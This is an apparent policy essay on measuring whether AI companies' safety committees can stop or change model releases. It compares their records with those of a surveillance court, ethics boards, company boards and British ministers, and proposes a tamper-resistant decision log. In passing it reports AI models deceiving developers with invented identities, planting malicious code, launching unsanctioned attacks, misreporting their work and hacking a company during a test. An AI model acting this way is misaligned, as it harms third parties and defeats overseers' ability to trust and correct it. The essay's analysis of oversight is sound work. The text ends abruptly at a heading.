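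In August, a White House official told Axios that OpenAI had "voluntarily informed" the administration that it planned to delay Astra. That same week, officials had briefed some companies on a planned process for evaluating models before release. A company that expects new rules may want to look careful while officials are writing them. The word "voluntarily" suggests that nobody in government ordered the delay, but it doesn't identify who at OpenAI did.

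OpenAI also had other new models to sell when it cancelled GPT-6 Astra's successor. It had released Astra less than four weeks earlier and added two cheaper models, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, the week before the cancellation. Israel National News' *OpenAI scraps new AI model release over safety standards* reports that a spokesperson said more models would follow soon. On the day of the developer conference, OpenAI updated Astra's system card to cover "dots", a line of always-on agents that run on Astra.

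Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, thought that losing a model just before the conference would hurt OpenAI, and pointed to users who were promising to switch to Anthropic. He is probably right that it did some harm, though it would have done much more if OpenAI had not had another new model.

Jackson also expected people to call the cancellation a publicity stunt meant to make OpenAI's technology seem frighteningly powerful. He didn't find this convincing, partly because investors had been reacting badly to talk of unsafe models. His doubt seems right, since a company that only wanted attention could have found a cheaper way to get it.

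These pressures would have made a delay likely with or without a strong committee, so a delay is weaker evidence that the committee had influence. Suppose, using invented numbers, that in a quiet year a company has a 40% chance of cancelling a release if its safety body is influential and a 5% chance if it is powerless. A cancellation is then 8 times as likely with an influential body as with a powerless one. After a summer like that of 2026, the chances might be 80% and 60%, and a cancellation is only about 1.3 times as likely. This ratio should fall for any plausible numbers.

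Outside pressure can make a committee stronger. Executives who usually ignore the SAG might listen to it after a public disaster. The SAG would then have had real power in September 2026, but might lose it once reporters moved on. A hold rate from these months, even if OpenAI published one, would therefore be a poor guide to calmer years.

On the day of the cancellation, the UK's AI Security Institute published a report on simulated tests of GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI left on the market. According to Jackson, the model carried out unsanctioned attacks more often than earlier OpenAI models had. It invented identities to deceive developers and slipped malicious code into open-source projects. It often seemed to know that it was in a simulation, though the institute's Robert Kirk noted that it also attacked targets it had said were real.

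OpenAI therefore withheld a model that exceeded its authority while it kept selling one that outside testers had just caught doing something similar. Jain's explanation suggests that this was because GPT-6.1 did worse than its predecessor on OpenAI's own tests. Requiring a new model to be no worse than the last one does little about faults the current product already has. A safety body that applied only this standard would have no reason to recall anything.

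The case is still evidence that staff objections can succeed at OpenAI, though nothing public shows that a committee's objection succeeded. Researchers there raised concerns about a model more capable than its predecessors, and management gave up a launch that was days or weeks away.

### Delays at Anthropic and Meta

Earlier in the year, Anthropic said it would not release its Mythos model to the public because the model was too good at finding unnoticed bugs in software, but it released a version several months later, according to the Kenyan broadcaster KBC. Axios reported that this version, released in June, was safer. Dianne Penn, a head of product management, called the release "deliberately more conservative." Under Anthropic's 2025 rules, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer would have made the decision, but neither appears in these accounts.

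On 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced a bigger delay. The company had paused the general release of new advanced models and postponed early training of its next model from November to January, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) adds that smaller research continued, that no incident had caused the delay, and that Amodei was prepared to extend it if he wasn't satisfied in January. Anthropic moved dozens of engineers from improving its models to safety and compliance.

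This delay is harder to explain away than the cancellation of GPT-6.1. Anthropic had gone public on 19 November, so Amodei was telling new shareholders to expect what he called "costly delays". He said he wanted to hold the company to a higher standard, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*. But if Amodei chose the delay himself, it reveals little about whether anyone could have forced it on him. In February, Anthropic had also dropped an earlier commitment to pause training, so its rules may not have required him to stop.

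Anthropic also introduced a blocking rule, under which it will wait 14 days before using a newly trained model to do research on future ones. The delay is automatic, and a reviewer who finds a problem in the second week can still raise it before the decision.

Meta also delayed a Muse model in 2026. The company had disclosed in August that a Muse model hacked another company during a cybersecurity test. Meta blamed the hack on a misconfiguration, KTVU reports. Who decided on the delay does not seem to be public, but if Meta followed its 2025 framework, its leadership made the decision.

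### What the companies told legislators

In October, British MPs questioned OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta about the safety of their agents. LBC's *OpenAI ‘not racing to the bottom’ on AI safety, MPs told* reports that Tom Duff Gordon, OpenAI's head of policy for Europe, the Middle East and Africa, brought up the cancellation of GPT-6.1 himself as "evidence that OpenAI takes safety really seriously".

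Duff Gordon's account doesn't quite match Jain's. He told the MPs that the model "didn't refuse enough" and hadn't made enough progress on alignment. Refusing usually means turning down harmful requests, while Jain had complained of a model that misreported its work and acted without permission. Duff Gordon may have been speaking imprecisely. A dated written decision would have shown which faults stopped the release, but the MPs had only a policy executive's summary.

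He also conflates two claims. The cancellation is fairly good evidence that in September OpenAI cared about safety, or about its reputation for safety. It is much weaker evidence that OpenAI's safety bodies could stop a release that management wanted, which is what people need to know about the next model.

Julie Menin, speaker of the New York City Council, asked representatives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google to promise under oath that they would not release a model that failed either an internal test or an evaluation by outsiders the company hadn't chosen. Such a promise would let outside evaluators block a release. None of the answers reported by the Paraguayan newspaper ABC Color contains it.

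Morgan Dwyer of OpenAI replied that the company would not release models it didn't consider safe. She said it had delayed launches to strengthen safeguards and would do so again. This sounds close to what Menin wanted, except that it leaves OpenAI to judge whether a model is safe, while under Menin's version a failed test would be enough to stop the release.

The others mostly talked about how hard it is to measure risk. Logan Graham of Anthropic called the process intricate and praised independent evaluations. Shane Cahill of Meta described several layers of safety measures and, when asked to quantify the risks, said he didn't want to be imprecise. Alice Friend of Google said there was not yet a rigorous scientific basis for putting exact probabilities on some catastrophic risks.

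The companies had a fair reason to be wary of promising never to release a model that fails any test. They run dozens of tests on a model, and many have no obvious pass mark. For example, Astra exceeded OpenAI's warning level on three of four biology tests, and the company's rules required stronger safeguards, not a ban. Such a promise would either block nearly every release or encourage companies to run fewer tests. But the companies could have offered to name a few tests whose failure would stop a release, and none did so in their reported answers. Dwyer agreed that voluntary commitments are not enough and said that OpenAI supports regulation of the most advanced models.

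### What outside experts made of the cancellation

Most of the experts who commented in September welcomed OpenAI's decision but disliked that OpenAI was the one to make it. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out*, Andrea Baronchelli, a professor at City St George's in London, found the debate odd, since nobody would ask whether a carmaker should sell a car with unreliable brakes. He added that OpenAI hadn't released enough information to show how likely the model was to cause harm. According to KBC, Tony Cohn of the Alan Turing Institute told the BBC that regulators should verify safety independently.

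Fazl Barez of the University of Oxford came closest to asking about the committees. He thought it was great news that a company would stop a release, but said people "need a way to determine how these decisions were made". He also warned that training a model to do better on the tests it failed doesn't necessarily fix the underlying problem. That warning applies to GPT-6.2, which OpenAI released seven weeks after the cancellation.

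Jackson called the decision "seemingly unilateral". He gave OpenAI credit for it, but thought it negligent to rely on any private company to make such a choice, since its competitors might rush ahead. Dwyer's testimony shows that Jackson and OpenAI disagree less than it seems. Neither side mentioned the SAG or the SSC, which suggests that outsiders had stopped expecting these bodies to decide.

### Models that may never reach customers

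By late November, staff at OpenAI and Anthropic were saying that some of their unreleased models might never reach the public. Exame, summarising an Axios report based on more than two dozen sources, wrote that the new models were better at mathematics and science than anything on sale, but harder to control in tests. People at the companies were discussing whether to keep such models internal or to stop training stronger ones. OpenAI said it had adopted safety requirements that could delay releases. Neither company had announced a general halt.

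If the companies keep their best models to themselves, fewer decisions will be about releases. A committee that could only block launches would have nothing to veto, even though employees might be using the model every day to build its successor. Anthropic acknowledged to Axios that keeping a system inside the company doesn't remove the risks. OpenAI's framework covers significant agents that it deploys only internally, so the SAG's advice could still matter. But customers would not notice a delay, and reporters would have no cancelled release date to ask about.

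## What the records of courts, ethics committees, company boards and ministries show

Courts, research ethics committees, company boards and government departments also have reviewers who almost never refuse anything. Some of these institutions keep much more detailed records than AI companies publish, so outsiders can sometimes see what happened before an approval. Reviewers usually look busier in these records than their refusals suggest, but there is less evidence that they changed anything important.

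### The court that approved over 99% of requests

The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, an American court that works mostly in secret, decides whether the government may spy on particular people for intelligence purposes. Based on the attorney general's annual figures, it seemed for years to approve over 99% of applications, and critics called it a rubber stamp.

Reggie Walton, then the court's presiding judge, replied in two letters to senators. Walton (2013) explained that the annual figures covered only final applications. The government normally had to send a proposed version at least seven days earlier. A lawyer on the court's staff checked it, phoned the Justice Department with questions and wrote an analysis of the application's weaknesses for the judge. The staff then passed the judge's preliminary view to the government, which could change the application, ask for a hearing,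 submit it unchanged or drop it. The annual figures did not include applications dropped at this stage.

The court had just begun to count these changes. Walton reported that from July to September 2013, the court's questions or actions led to a substantive change in 24.4% of matters, either to the information the government provided or to the powers it received. He excluded corrections of typing errors. He warned that it could be "a judgment call" whether a change was substantial and whether the court alone had caused it.

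Walton pointed out that judges refused even fewer requests for ordinary wiretaps, 5 of 13,593 between 2008 and 2012. If a low refusal rate proved weakness, the ordinary courts would be weaker still. That's a fair reply to the critics, though both kinds of court may be too lenient.

The new figure didn't convince everyone. Techdirt's *FISA Court Argues To Senate That It's Not A Rubber Stamp* (2013) ran under the mocking label "from the sometimes-it-requests-changes dept". The law professor Steve Vladeck wrote in *Two FISA Data Questions for Joel Brenner* (2013) that Walton's letter "does provide significant data" on the court's dealings with the government, but he told CIO that the data alone was "practically useless without a deeper sense of the nature of the push back". These statements can both be right, because the figure showed that the judges intervened often, but not whether they had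 denied the government anything it badly wanted.

Since 2015, the law has required yearly counts of the orders that the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court grants, modifies and denies, according to the Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts' *Director's Report on Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Courts' Activities*. The counts include proposed applications that the government dropped after learning that the court wouldn't grant them. The report's table covers electronic surveillance and physical searches, which make up most of the court's cases.

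| Result | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Granted as proposed | 228 (74%) | 157 (61%) |
| Modified | 64 (21%) | 82 (32%) |
| Denied in part | 15 (5%) | 15 (6%) |
| Denied in full | 0 | 3 (1%) |

The U.S. Department of Justice (2026) published the courts' 2025 figures alongside its own count of final applications for electronic surveillance. The department reported that the court approved all 250 final applications and modified 8 of them, or about 3%. The courts' figures, which start from what the government first proposed, show that the court changed or refused 39%. The two counts cover slightly different applications, but most of the gap arises because the department starts counting later in the process.

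The newer statistics support only part of Walton's defence. He wrote that the government altered many applications before final submission and withheld some entirely, often because a judge would not have approved them. Alterations are clearly common. But there were no complete refusals in 2024 and three in 2025, counting applications the government dropped on the court's advice. Practice may have changed since 2013, or Walton may have made withdrawals sound more common than they were.

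The partial denials are probably the best evidence that the court can frustrate the government, because in those cases it refused some of the targets, places or methods of collection. Modifications vary more, since the Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts counts both changes to the description of a target and new reporting requirements. It doesn't count changes that the government makes to the application, such as adding facts to show probable cause. Walton's 24.4% included such changes, so the recent figures understate the court's activity by his standard.

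These numbers show that the court does not simply sign whatever arrives. A critic can still argue that it grants too much, because the statistics don't show which applications it should have refused. In terms of the earlier formula, the dispute is mostly about the objection rate. The government legally needs the court's approval, though Walton mentioned that judges ask about past failures to comply with orders.

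The court handles secret material but still publishes how often it refuses requests. Zico Kolter cited confidentiality when he declined to say whether OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee (SSC) had halted a release. Confidentiality is a much stronger reason to withhold the details of the committee's decisions than to withhold how many releases it has halted.

### Research ethics committees

Universities and hospitals usually need approval from an ethics committee, called an institutional review board in the United States, before they can experiment on people. Under US federal rules, a university's officials may refuse a study that the board approved, but they may not approve one that it rejected. OpenAI's management, by contrast, can reject the advice of the company's Safety Advisory Group (SAG). Sahoo and colleagues cite institutional review boards as a precedent for giving reviewers a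 binding veto over AI research.

The committees rarely reject a study outright. As a rough guide, committees in Britain and America refuse well under a tenth of the studies that go to a full meeting, and ask for changes or clarifications to most of the rest. Exact rates depend on how a committee records its decisions, since one may record a rejection where another tells the researcher to revise and resubmit. There doesn't appear to be a national count of American boards' decisions comparable to the surveillance court's.

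Researchers have long complained that many of these changes are trivial. A committee may spend weeks on the wording of a consent form and leave the experiment as it was. Suppose, hypothetically, that a committee requires changes to 70 of 100 studies, but only 7 of the changes make a study safer. A modification rate of 70% would be accurate but would greatly exaggerate the committee's contribution. But a wording change can matter a lot to a patient who didn't know she could leave the trial.

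Ethics committees therefore show that a body can have power and still use much of it on minor matters. Even proof that a company always obeys its safety body would not show that the body asks for anything worthwhile. Records of rejections and changes also miss a committee's influence on how researchers design their studies before review.

### What directors do in closed meetings

Company boards are closer to OpenAI's SSC, which is a committee of directors. Their meetings are private, but *What do Boards Really Do?* (Schwartz-Ziv and Weisbach, 2011) uses complete minutes from eleven Israeli companies in which the government held a large stake. The 4,758 pages of minutes cover one year at each company between 2007 and 2009 and record what each person said at 402 meetings of boards and their committees.

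Schwartz-Ziv sorted the minutes into 2,459 items by hand. For each one, she noted whether the board made a decision or only heard an update, and whether any decision followed the chief executive's proposal fully, partly or not at all. She also recorded requests for more information and "initiatives", in which the directors altered a proposal or came up with their own policy. She reviewed her coding at least twice, but no one else coded the minutes independently.

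The directors voted against the chief executive in 0.9% of decisions and departed partly from the proposal in another 1.5%. In 99% of cases, they were given only one option. The working paper's abstract gives 3.3% as the rate of disagreement, but its text uses that figure for votes that weren't unanimous. The published version, *What do boards really do?* (Schwartz-Ziv and Weisbach, 2013), corrects the rate of disagreement to 2.5%.

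The directors were more active before the vote, asking for further information on 8% of items and taking an initiative on 8.1%. In 63% of meetings they did at least one of these things or failed to vote with the chief executive. The same minutes could therefore be used to show that directors usually get involved, or that they nearly always agree with the chief executive, as they did 97.5% of the time. The 63% is high partly because an average meeting dealt with about six items, and one question about any of them was enough for the meeting to count.

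Two of the boards thought their chief executive's proposed budget was much too large. One demanded a new budget with big cuts. At the other company, the chief executive replied that such interference came close to a vote of no confidence in him, and the board approved his budget. The minutes record the second board's objection, but a list of votes would show only its approval.

Much of the directors' activity concerned audits, contracts and staff. On business questions they departed from the chief executive's proposal only 1% of the time. At one company, the chief executive chose a new strategic partner himself and informed the board, which voted only on the legal papers two meetings later. The study classed one board's new policy on which employees got company cars as a "major" initiative. Like ethics committees, boards can be very active yet have little influence over the most important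 decisions.

But the minutes also supported the opposite view, because some boards had removed their chief executive without appearing to. Four of the eleven companies replaced or were replacing their chief executive during the year, and at least two of these departures only looked voluntary. In one case, directors repeatedly told a struggling chief executive that they had lost confidence in him, he found a job elsewhere, and the company publicly thanked him for his contribution. Schwartz-Ziv and Weisbach worked out what had happened partly through short interviews with directors.

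They conclude that boards are "active monitors" that mostly supervise managers and occasionally make decisions themselves. The minutes don't cover private conversations between directors and the chief executive, so some objections may be missing. The sample is also small, and it is unusual because ministers appointed the directors, whose pay was modest and didn't depend on the company's performance.

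Chinese listed companies must disclose publicly when a director dissents. *Independent Directors' Dissent on Boards* (Khanna and Ma, 2013) uses these disclosures to study when independent directors speak up. The working paper reports that dissenters tended to give mild, subjective reasons and rarely criticised management openly. A reader of the disclosures would therefore learn that a director had objected, but often not how serious the objection was.

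The journal version of *Independent Directors' Dissent on Boards* found that directors were more likely to dissent after the chair who had appointed them left, or in the 60 days before a chair left. The obvious explanation is that they had kept quiet out of loyalty or caution. It's also possible that companies in trouble both lose their chairs and give directors more to object to. If loyalty or caution does explain the pattern, members of the SAG may also hold back objections, because they owe their seats to management.

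Researchers disagree about whether directors benefit from dissenting. Jiang, Wan and Zhao (2016), in *Reputation Concerns of Independent Directors*, studied votes from 2004 to 2012 and found that dissenters eventually got more seats on other boards and faced a lower risk of regulatory sanctions. *Does independent directors' monitoring affect reputation?* found no job-market reward, possibly because Chinese companies prefer directors who leave management alone.

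Jiang and colleagues also found that dissent improved companies mainly because shareholders, creditors and regulators reacted to it. A director who loses a vote may still have some effect if the public learns of the dissent. Outsiders can't react to objections from an AI company's reviewers while those objections stay in internal files.

### The written orders of British ministers

In Britain, the government normally publishes a record when a minister overrules a department's permanent secretary, its most senior official, on spending. The permanent secretary answers directly to Parliament for how the department spends its money. According to the Institute for Government, a think tank, the permanent secretary can object if spending fails the Treasury's tests of regularity, propriety, value for money or feasibility. If the minister insists, the permanent secretary must ask for a written order,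 known as a ministerial direction. The permanent secretary then carries out the decision, but the minister takes responsibility for it.

According to *Ministerial Directions*, the government's list, departments have been expected to publish these orders since 2011, except where the matter is confidential. An AI company would have something similar if its management had to sign a statement each time it launched a model against its safety body's advice. OpenAI's frameworks don't specifically require the company to record such a decision.

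Hansard (2000), the official record of Parliament, gives the Treasury's counts of ministerial directions for the 1990s. Civil Service World's *Ministerial directions shot up amid pandemic, analysis finds* gives more recent counts.

| Period | Directions in each year | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 1990–1994 | 1, 2, 4, 1, 0 | Hansard |
| 1995–1999 | 5, 0, 2, 5, 5 | Hansard |
| 2000, to July | 1 | Hansard |
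| 2011–2014 | None published | *Ministerial Directions* |
| 2018–2020 | 7, 5, 19 | Civil Service World |

The older counts aren't fully reliable. An earlier article in Civil Service World lists five directions for 1992, while the Treasury listed four. The Treasury also apologised for leaving a 2001 direction off its list (Hansard, 2002). When an MP asked in 2000 for the ministers' justifications for these overrides, the Treasury answered that it didn't hold them centrally, according to Hansard.

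A year with no directions could mean that ministers listened to officials. Tim Durrant of the Institute for Government writes that ministers normally choose another option when officials warn them that a policy may be poor value or hard to carry out. But Gus O'Donnell, a former head of the civil service, called the direction the "nuclear option", and officials may hesitate to seek one because of that reputation. They might instead soften their objections or persuade themselves that the spending is acceptable.

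Chance can explain some of the empty years. The Treasury counted 25 directions from 1990 to 1999, an average of 2.5 a year. If they arrived independently at that rate, a given year would have about an 8% chance of having none, and a decade would have about a 20% chance of containing two or more empty years. So 1994 and 1996 don't need a special explanation. At the same rate, a given run of four years would have only about a 1 in 22,000 chance of being empty, as 2011 to 2014 was.

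Those four years began when publication became the norm. Publication may have given officials more influence, by making ministers keener to avoid an embarrassing override, or less, by making officials more reluctant to start a public row. Another possibility, among others, is that the government was cutting budgets and proposed fewer doubtful projects. The counts aren't enough to tell which explanation is right, for the same reason that a safety body's empty record is ambiguous.

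When the transport secretary ended the run by ordering his permanent secretary to accept poor value for money, the Institute for Government's *One direction* described it as unlikely that the civil service had lost confidence in ministers or that relations had broken down, but hard to be sure until the system became more transparent.

A high count can mislead too, because an override doesn't always mean that officials and ministers disagreed about what to do. Most of the 19 directions in 2020 concerned support for businesses during the pandemic. Officials couldn't promise that the schemes would be good value, and some departments needed permission to break their spending limits. An official in that position might think the minister is right and still want a direction as protection against later criticism by a committee of MPs.

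Ministers can also give directions in secret. Parallel Parliament's *Ministerial Powers* reproduces an answer in which the government said that ministers had published no directions since 6 July 2024 and that it does not publish information on confidential ones. The official list now has headings for 2025 and 2026, so ministers have presumably published some since that answer. Even when a direction is confidential, the official must share it with the chairs of two parliamentary committees and explain why it is secret, so someone outside the government knows whether ministers gave any directions in a period when none were published.

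Outsiders cannot calculate how often ministers give way, because the published list contains only the objections that officials lost. If a department has three directions, its officials may have objected three times and lost each time, or objected 300 times and nearly always won.

### Differences between these institutions and an AI company

The most important difference is that an AI company reviews its own products. The surveillance court's judges don't work for the intelligence agencies, and a permanent secretary answers to Parliament as well as to the minister. Ethics committees often belong to the university whose research they review, but American law protects their refusals. OpenAI's SAG has none of these protections, and its members work for the company that wants to sell the model. A modification rate of 25% would therefore be harder to interpret at OpenAI than at the court, because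 management might accept only the changes it didn't mind making.

AI companies also write the standards their reviewers apply, whereas Congress sets the legal test for surveillance and the Treasury sets the rules departments must follow. A falling modification rate at OpenAI could therefore simply mean that the company had relaxed its own rules.

The Israeli boards are a closer match for the SSC because they also oversaw their own companies. They could force out a chief executive, which probably made managers take their questions more seriously than one would guess from the voting figures. That threat is weaker at OpenAI, whose directors fired Sam Altman in 2023 and had to take him back within days.

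Even if an AI company published everything, the small number of cases would make its safety body's record hard to interpret. The surveillance court changed or refused 100 of 257 applications in 2025. If those were a random sample of its work, its underlying rate would probably lie between 33% and 45%. If a safety body required changes to 5 of 20 models, the same calculation would give a range of about 9% to 49%, so a body that intervened twice as often the next year might not have become any stricter.

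Surveillance applications also resemble one another more than AI models do. A court that sees hundreds of similar requests can develop a routine, and its average modification rate describes most of its work fairly well. A safety body may review 19 minor updates and one model that could help someone attack a power grid. If it required small changes to every update and approved the dangerous model unchanged, its modification rate would be 95%.

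## Records that would tell a weak body from an influential one

A count of modifications can be as misleading as a count of vetoes unless someone records what changed, who asked for the change and whether the developers had already planned it. A company could keep this information in a decision log, with dated entries for each submission, objection, required change, decision and override. Much of the material should already exist. OpenAI, for example, promises to document the reports its Safety Advisory Group receives and the group's reasoning.

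In *Who Can Say No?*, Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues (2026) propose a similar record for every consequential decision about an advanced AI system. Before acting on a decision, the company would write down who supplied the evidence, who challenged it, who decided, and whether anyone could still stop or undo it. It would also publish how many decisions were challenged, how many changed as a result and how many were stopped. They think the number changed is the most informative, and warn that "a count of stops is not a score". Three of the four authors work on tools for reviewing decisions and disclose their interest in the idea.

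### The fields of a decision log

Larkfield, the invented company whose safety committee objected to its coding agent three times, could have kept a log like this. The last column shows whether each field helps to measure the fault rate *u*, the objection rate *d* or the hold rate *h*.

| Field | Larkfield's entry | Helps to measure |
|---|---|---|
| Version and release date first submitted | Agent without a conversation filter, 1 June | *u* |
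| Evidence supplied | Misuse tests, in English only | *d* |
| Time allowed for review | Three weeks | *d* |
| Each objection and its severity | Writes hacking tools if the user splits the request (severe); filter fails in Portuguese (severe); runs overnight unsupervised (moderate) | *u* × *d* |
| Changes required | Add a filter; fix it for Portuguese; remove the overnight feature | *h* |
| Changes made | The first two | *h* |
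| Who decided | The committee on the June date; the chief executive on the overnight feature | *h* |
| Overrides, with written reasons | Overnight feature: "risk is small" | *h* |
| Releases that skipped review | August version with the filter off | How much the other fields cover |

The first field has to record more than the model's name. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) reviews Google DeepMind's argument that one of its models was unable to scheme against its developers. It recommends that developers specify the exact version under review, the versions of any monitors, and which changes would invalidate the case. They should also state whether the case covers the model alone or also its tools, memory and human overseers. Without these details, Larkfield's sales department could say that the committee had already approved the model sold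 in August.

The evidence and time fields help explain a low *d*, for example by showing whether reviewers overlooked a failed test or never received it. Rosenbacke and colleagues want companies to publish how long they took to build each system and how long outsiders took to check it, but they caution that a long review can be inadequate and a short one excellent.

Objections alone don't show how many faults there were or what share of them the reviewers found. Six justified objections in 20 reviews could mean that reviewers found all of six faults or half of twelve. The hold rate, the share of objections the company obeys, is easier to measure because the log records both what the reviewers required and what the company did. Larkfield obeyed two objections out of three. A real log would also need an entry for partial compliance, such as Google's limited launch of Bard.

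The safety body can't fill in the last field, because it never receives the releases that bypass it. Someone has to compare its log with the engineers' list of deployments, which should include models that only employees use. Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025), in *AI Behind Closed Doors*, expect companies to deploy their most advanced systems internally first, and perhaps never to release some of them.

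### Two bodies without a veto between them

Suppose two safety bodies each reviewed 20 submissions last year and vetoed none. The weak one gets a material change in 10% of its reviews, because developers occasionally take a suggestion when it suits them. The influential one gets a material change in 40%. A change is material if it noticeably alters what the model can do, who can use it or how well its safeguards work.

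An outsider opens one of the two logs without knowing whose it is and finds material changes in 8 of the 20 reviews. The influential body had about an 18% chance of producing exactly eight, and the weak body had about one chance in 2,800. The ratio between them is

(0.4 / 0.1)⁸ × (0.6 / 0.9)¹² ≈ 505

so the log favours the influential reading by about 500 to 1. Someone who began with no opinion should now be over 99% confident. In the earlier example, 20 reviews without a veto shifted the odds by only about 1.2 to 1.

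The 500 depends on both the invented rates and the number of changes. If weak bodies get material changes in 20% of reviews, eight changes favour the influential reading by only 8 to 1. With the original rates, five changes would be nearly uninformative (about 2 to 1), and two would favour the weak reading by about 90 to 1. But a low count needs more caution than a high one, because developers who fix everything beforehand leave reviewers with little to change.

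### How to fake an influential record

Suppose the weak body learns that outsiders are counting changes. It starts asking for small ones, such as an extra paragraph of documentation or a renamed setting, until it logs changes in 40% of reviews, as the influential body does. Both bodies are then equally likely to log eight changes in 20 reviews, so the likelihood ratio is 1 instead of 500.

Even the suspicion of padding makes a log much weaker evidence. If there is a 10% chance that a weak body would pad its log in this way, the ratio is only about 10 to 1, and more reviews can't raise it. If the chance is 1%, the ratio is about 84 to 1. A company that wants people to believe its log should therefore work harder on preventing padding than on making the log longer.

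As a safeguard, the company could have two outside graders judge which changes were material by comparing the first submission with the released version, without knowing who asked for each change. The *Collaborative Human-Agent Protocol (CHAP)* (2026), a format for recording how people correct the work of AI agents, suggests what the graders should receive. It keeps the original, the exact differences, the reviewer's reasons and the time, and it has a flag that distinguishes better wording of the same decision from a new decision. Users decide what counts as the same decision, so a company that set the flag itself could still pad its log by marking rewordings as new decisions.

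The comparison still works if the graders make some mistakes. If the weak body adds a trivial edit to every review that had no material change, and the graders wrongly accept 10% of these edits, its apparent rate of material changes rises from 10% to 19%. Eight material changes in 20 reviews would still favour the influential body by more than 10 to 1, if its rate stayed at 40%.

Reviewers should also record their objections and rate the severity of each before management replies and before anyone knows how the release went. After a disaster, people tend to remember having had doubts. A log that nobody could edit would have preserved whatever Google's reviewers first wrote about Bard. Rosenbacke and colleagues argue that late entries can show that a company heard a dissenter, but not that the dissent could have changed anything.

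The first submission also needs to be kept unchanged, or developers could later replace it with a cleaner version and claim that *u* had always been low. *Agentic process evidence* (2026) describes records of coding agents' work in which each log carries a digest, a short string that is computed from a file and changes if anybody alters the file. A company could give an outsider the digest of a submission on the day it arrived. The digest would reveal nothing about the model, but the outsider could use it years later to check that the file was the original. Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025), in *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, propose a similar check that the model a company deployed is the one its evaluators tested.

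Freezing the submission allows another trick. Developers can leave out a filter they always intended to add, wait for the reviewers to demand it, and then add it. The change is material, but the reviewers had no influence on it. To catch this, the company would also have to freeze the development plan, so that graders could discount changes already in it. Developers might keep such a plan in their heads, though a large team would find it hard to build a filter without writing anything down.

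### Faults planted on purpose

A log doesn't contain the faults that reviewers missed. People discover some of them after release, but slowly, and mostly when they cause trouble. A faster way to measure *d* is to submit faults deliberately and see whether the reviewers object.

*Human Subjects Research* (Kutz, 2009) describes how the US Government Accountability Office, which investigates for Congress, tested three research ethics committees. The office's investigators invented a medical device company, forged a researcher's credentials and asked the committees to approve tests of a fake surgical device on women. According to Medical Device Daily, the congressional committee that requested the test wanted to know whether such boards were "rubber stamping" studies.

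One board approved the study unanimously "after only minor edits" and described the proposal in its minutes as "probably very safe". It never checked the investigators' false claim that the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had cleared the device. The other two boards asked questions the investigators couldn't answer, including one about the results of animal tests that had never taken place. A member of one of these two boards told Kutz's team that the proposal was the "riskiest thing I've ever seen on this board".

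The board that approved the fake device would get credit for a modification in a log that counted every edit. That board, Coast IRB, later agreed to stop reviewing new FDA-regulated studies (Koustas, 2009, *IRB Caught in GAO Sting is Closing its Doors*). The investigators had picked three boards with relatively light paperwork, so the test doesn't give a value of *d* for ethics committees in general.

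An AI company could test the SAG or an equivalent body by sending it an altered safety report for an old model. The company might swap in results from a weaker version of the model, or delete a test that the model failed. The choice of fault matters because some faults are much harder to catch than others. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and gave the papers to AI reviewing systems. The best system caught 71 errors and the worst caught 30. Every system missed the same seven errors, all of which were omissions, where Litvak had deleted information instead of inserting a mistake.

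Committees may not share the blind spots of AI reviewers, but missing omissions is worrying because a developer can leave out an awkward test without writing anything false. Litvak also didn't measure false alarms. A safety body that objected to everything would catch every planted fault, so the company should mix in sound reports and count how many the reviewers reject.

Companies could also inflate *d* by planting obvious faults, or understate it by planting faults that don't matter. *Tampered ML* (2026), a project that inserts flaws into the designs of published machine-learning experiments, has a sensible check for this. It shows people the original and altered designs side by side, asks which is sounder, and only then reveals the flaw and asks whether it was fair and consequential. People outside the safety body could vet planted safety faults in the same way.

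If reviewers caught 16 of 20 planted faults, their true detection rate would probably lie between 56% and 94%. That range is narrow enough to distinguish them from the inattentive reviewers in the earlier example, who objected to only 6% of faults, but too wide to tell good reviewers from excellent ones.

The result would probably also be too high. Nobody's bonus depends on a fake submission, so reviewers who suspect a test risk nothing by objecting. Objecting to the chief executive's favourite product a week before launch takes more courage. The test would be more realistic if the reviewers believed that the submission was urgent and management wanted it, but reviewers with 20 real reviews a year might soon resent the wasted time.

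### Submissions before and after a change in power

Unlike planted faults, a change in the safety body's power could show whether developers submit sound models because they expect objections or because they are careful anyway. If management takes away the body's power to stop releases, *u* should rise in the first case and stay about the same in the second. Weingast and Moran's study of Congress and the Federal Trade Commission took a similar approach.

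Suppose a company gives its safety body a binding veto. Outsiders grade the frozen first submissions and find faults in 30% of those from the year before and 10% of those from the year after. Over the same period, the share of faulty submissions also falls from 30% to 22% among minor updates that the body doesn't review. Developers were apparently getting more careful anyway, so the veto may account for only 12 points of the 20-point drop.

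With 20 reviewed submissions a year, these rates mean six faulty submissions in the year before the change and two in the year after. If those eight had fallen at random across the two years, the second year would have had two or fewer about 12% of the time. Two years of records from one company would therefore be only suggestive evidence.

The timing of such changes is also a problem, because companies tend to strengthen reviewers after a scandal, when developers are being careful for other reasons. Companies may also change the safety standard at the same time, so graders should apply one standard to submissions from both years without knowing which year each came from.

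For four centuries, the Catholic Church had an official, the devil's advocate, who argued against each candidate for sainthood. Pope John Paul II stripped the office of its power in 1983, and he canonised more people than his predecessors of the previous five centuries combined. Rosenbacke and colleagues conclude from this history that removing the objector raises output without necessarily improving it. But a pope who removes the objector may already have wanted more saints. Likewise, a company that weakens its safety body probably wants faster releases, so a rise in releases wouldn't show how much the body had been holding them back. The fault rate of first submissions is a better measure, though rushing could affect that too.

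OpenAI has already had changes that might be worth studying, such as Sam Altman's departure from its board's Safety and Security Committee (SSC) in 2024. But submissions from before and after a change can be compared only if somebody kept the earlier ones. Companies therefore have a reason to start saving unaltered copies now, even if they don't yet plan to let anyone grade them.

### Objections to keeping such a log

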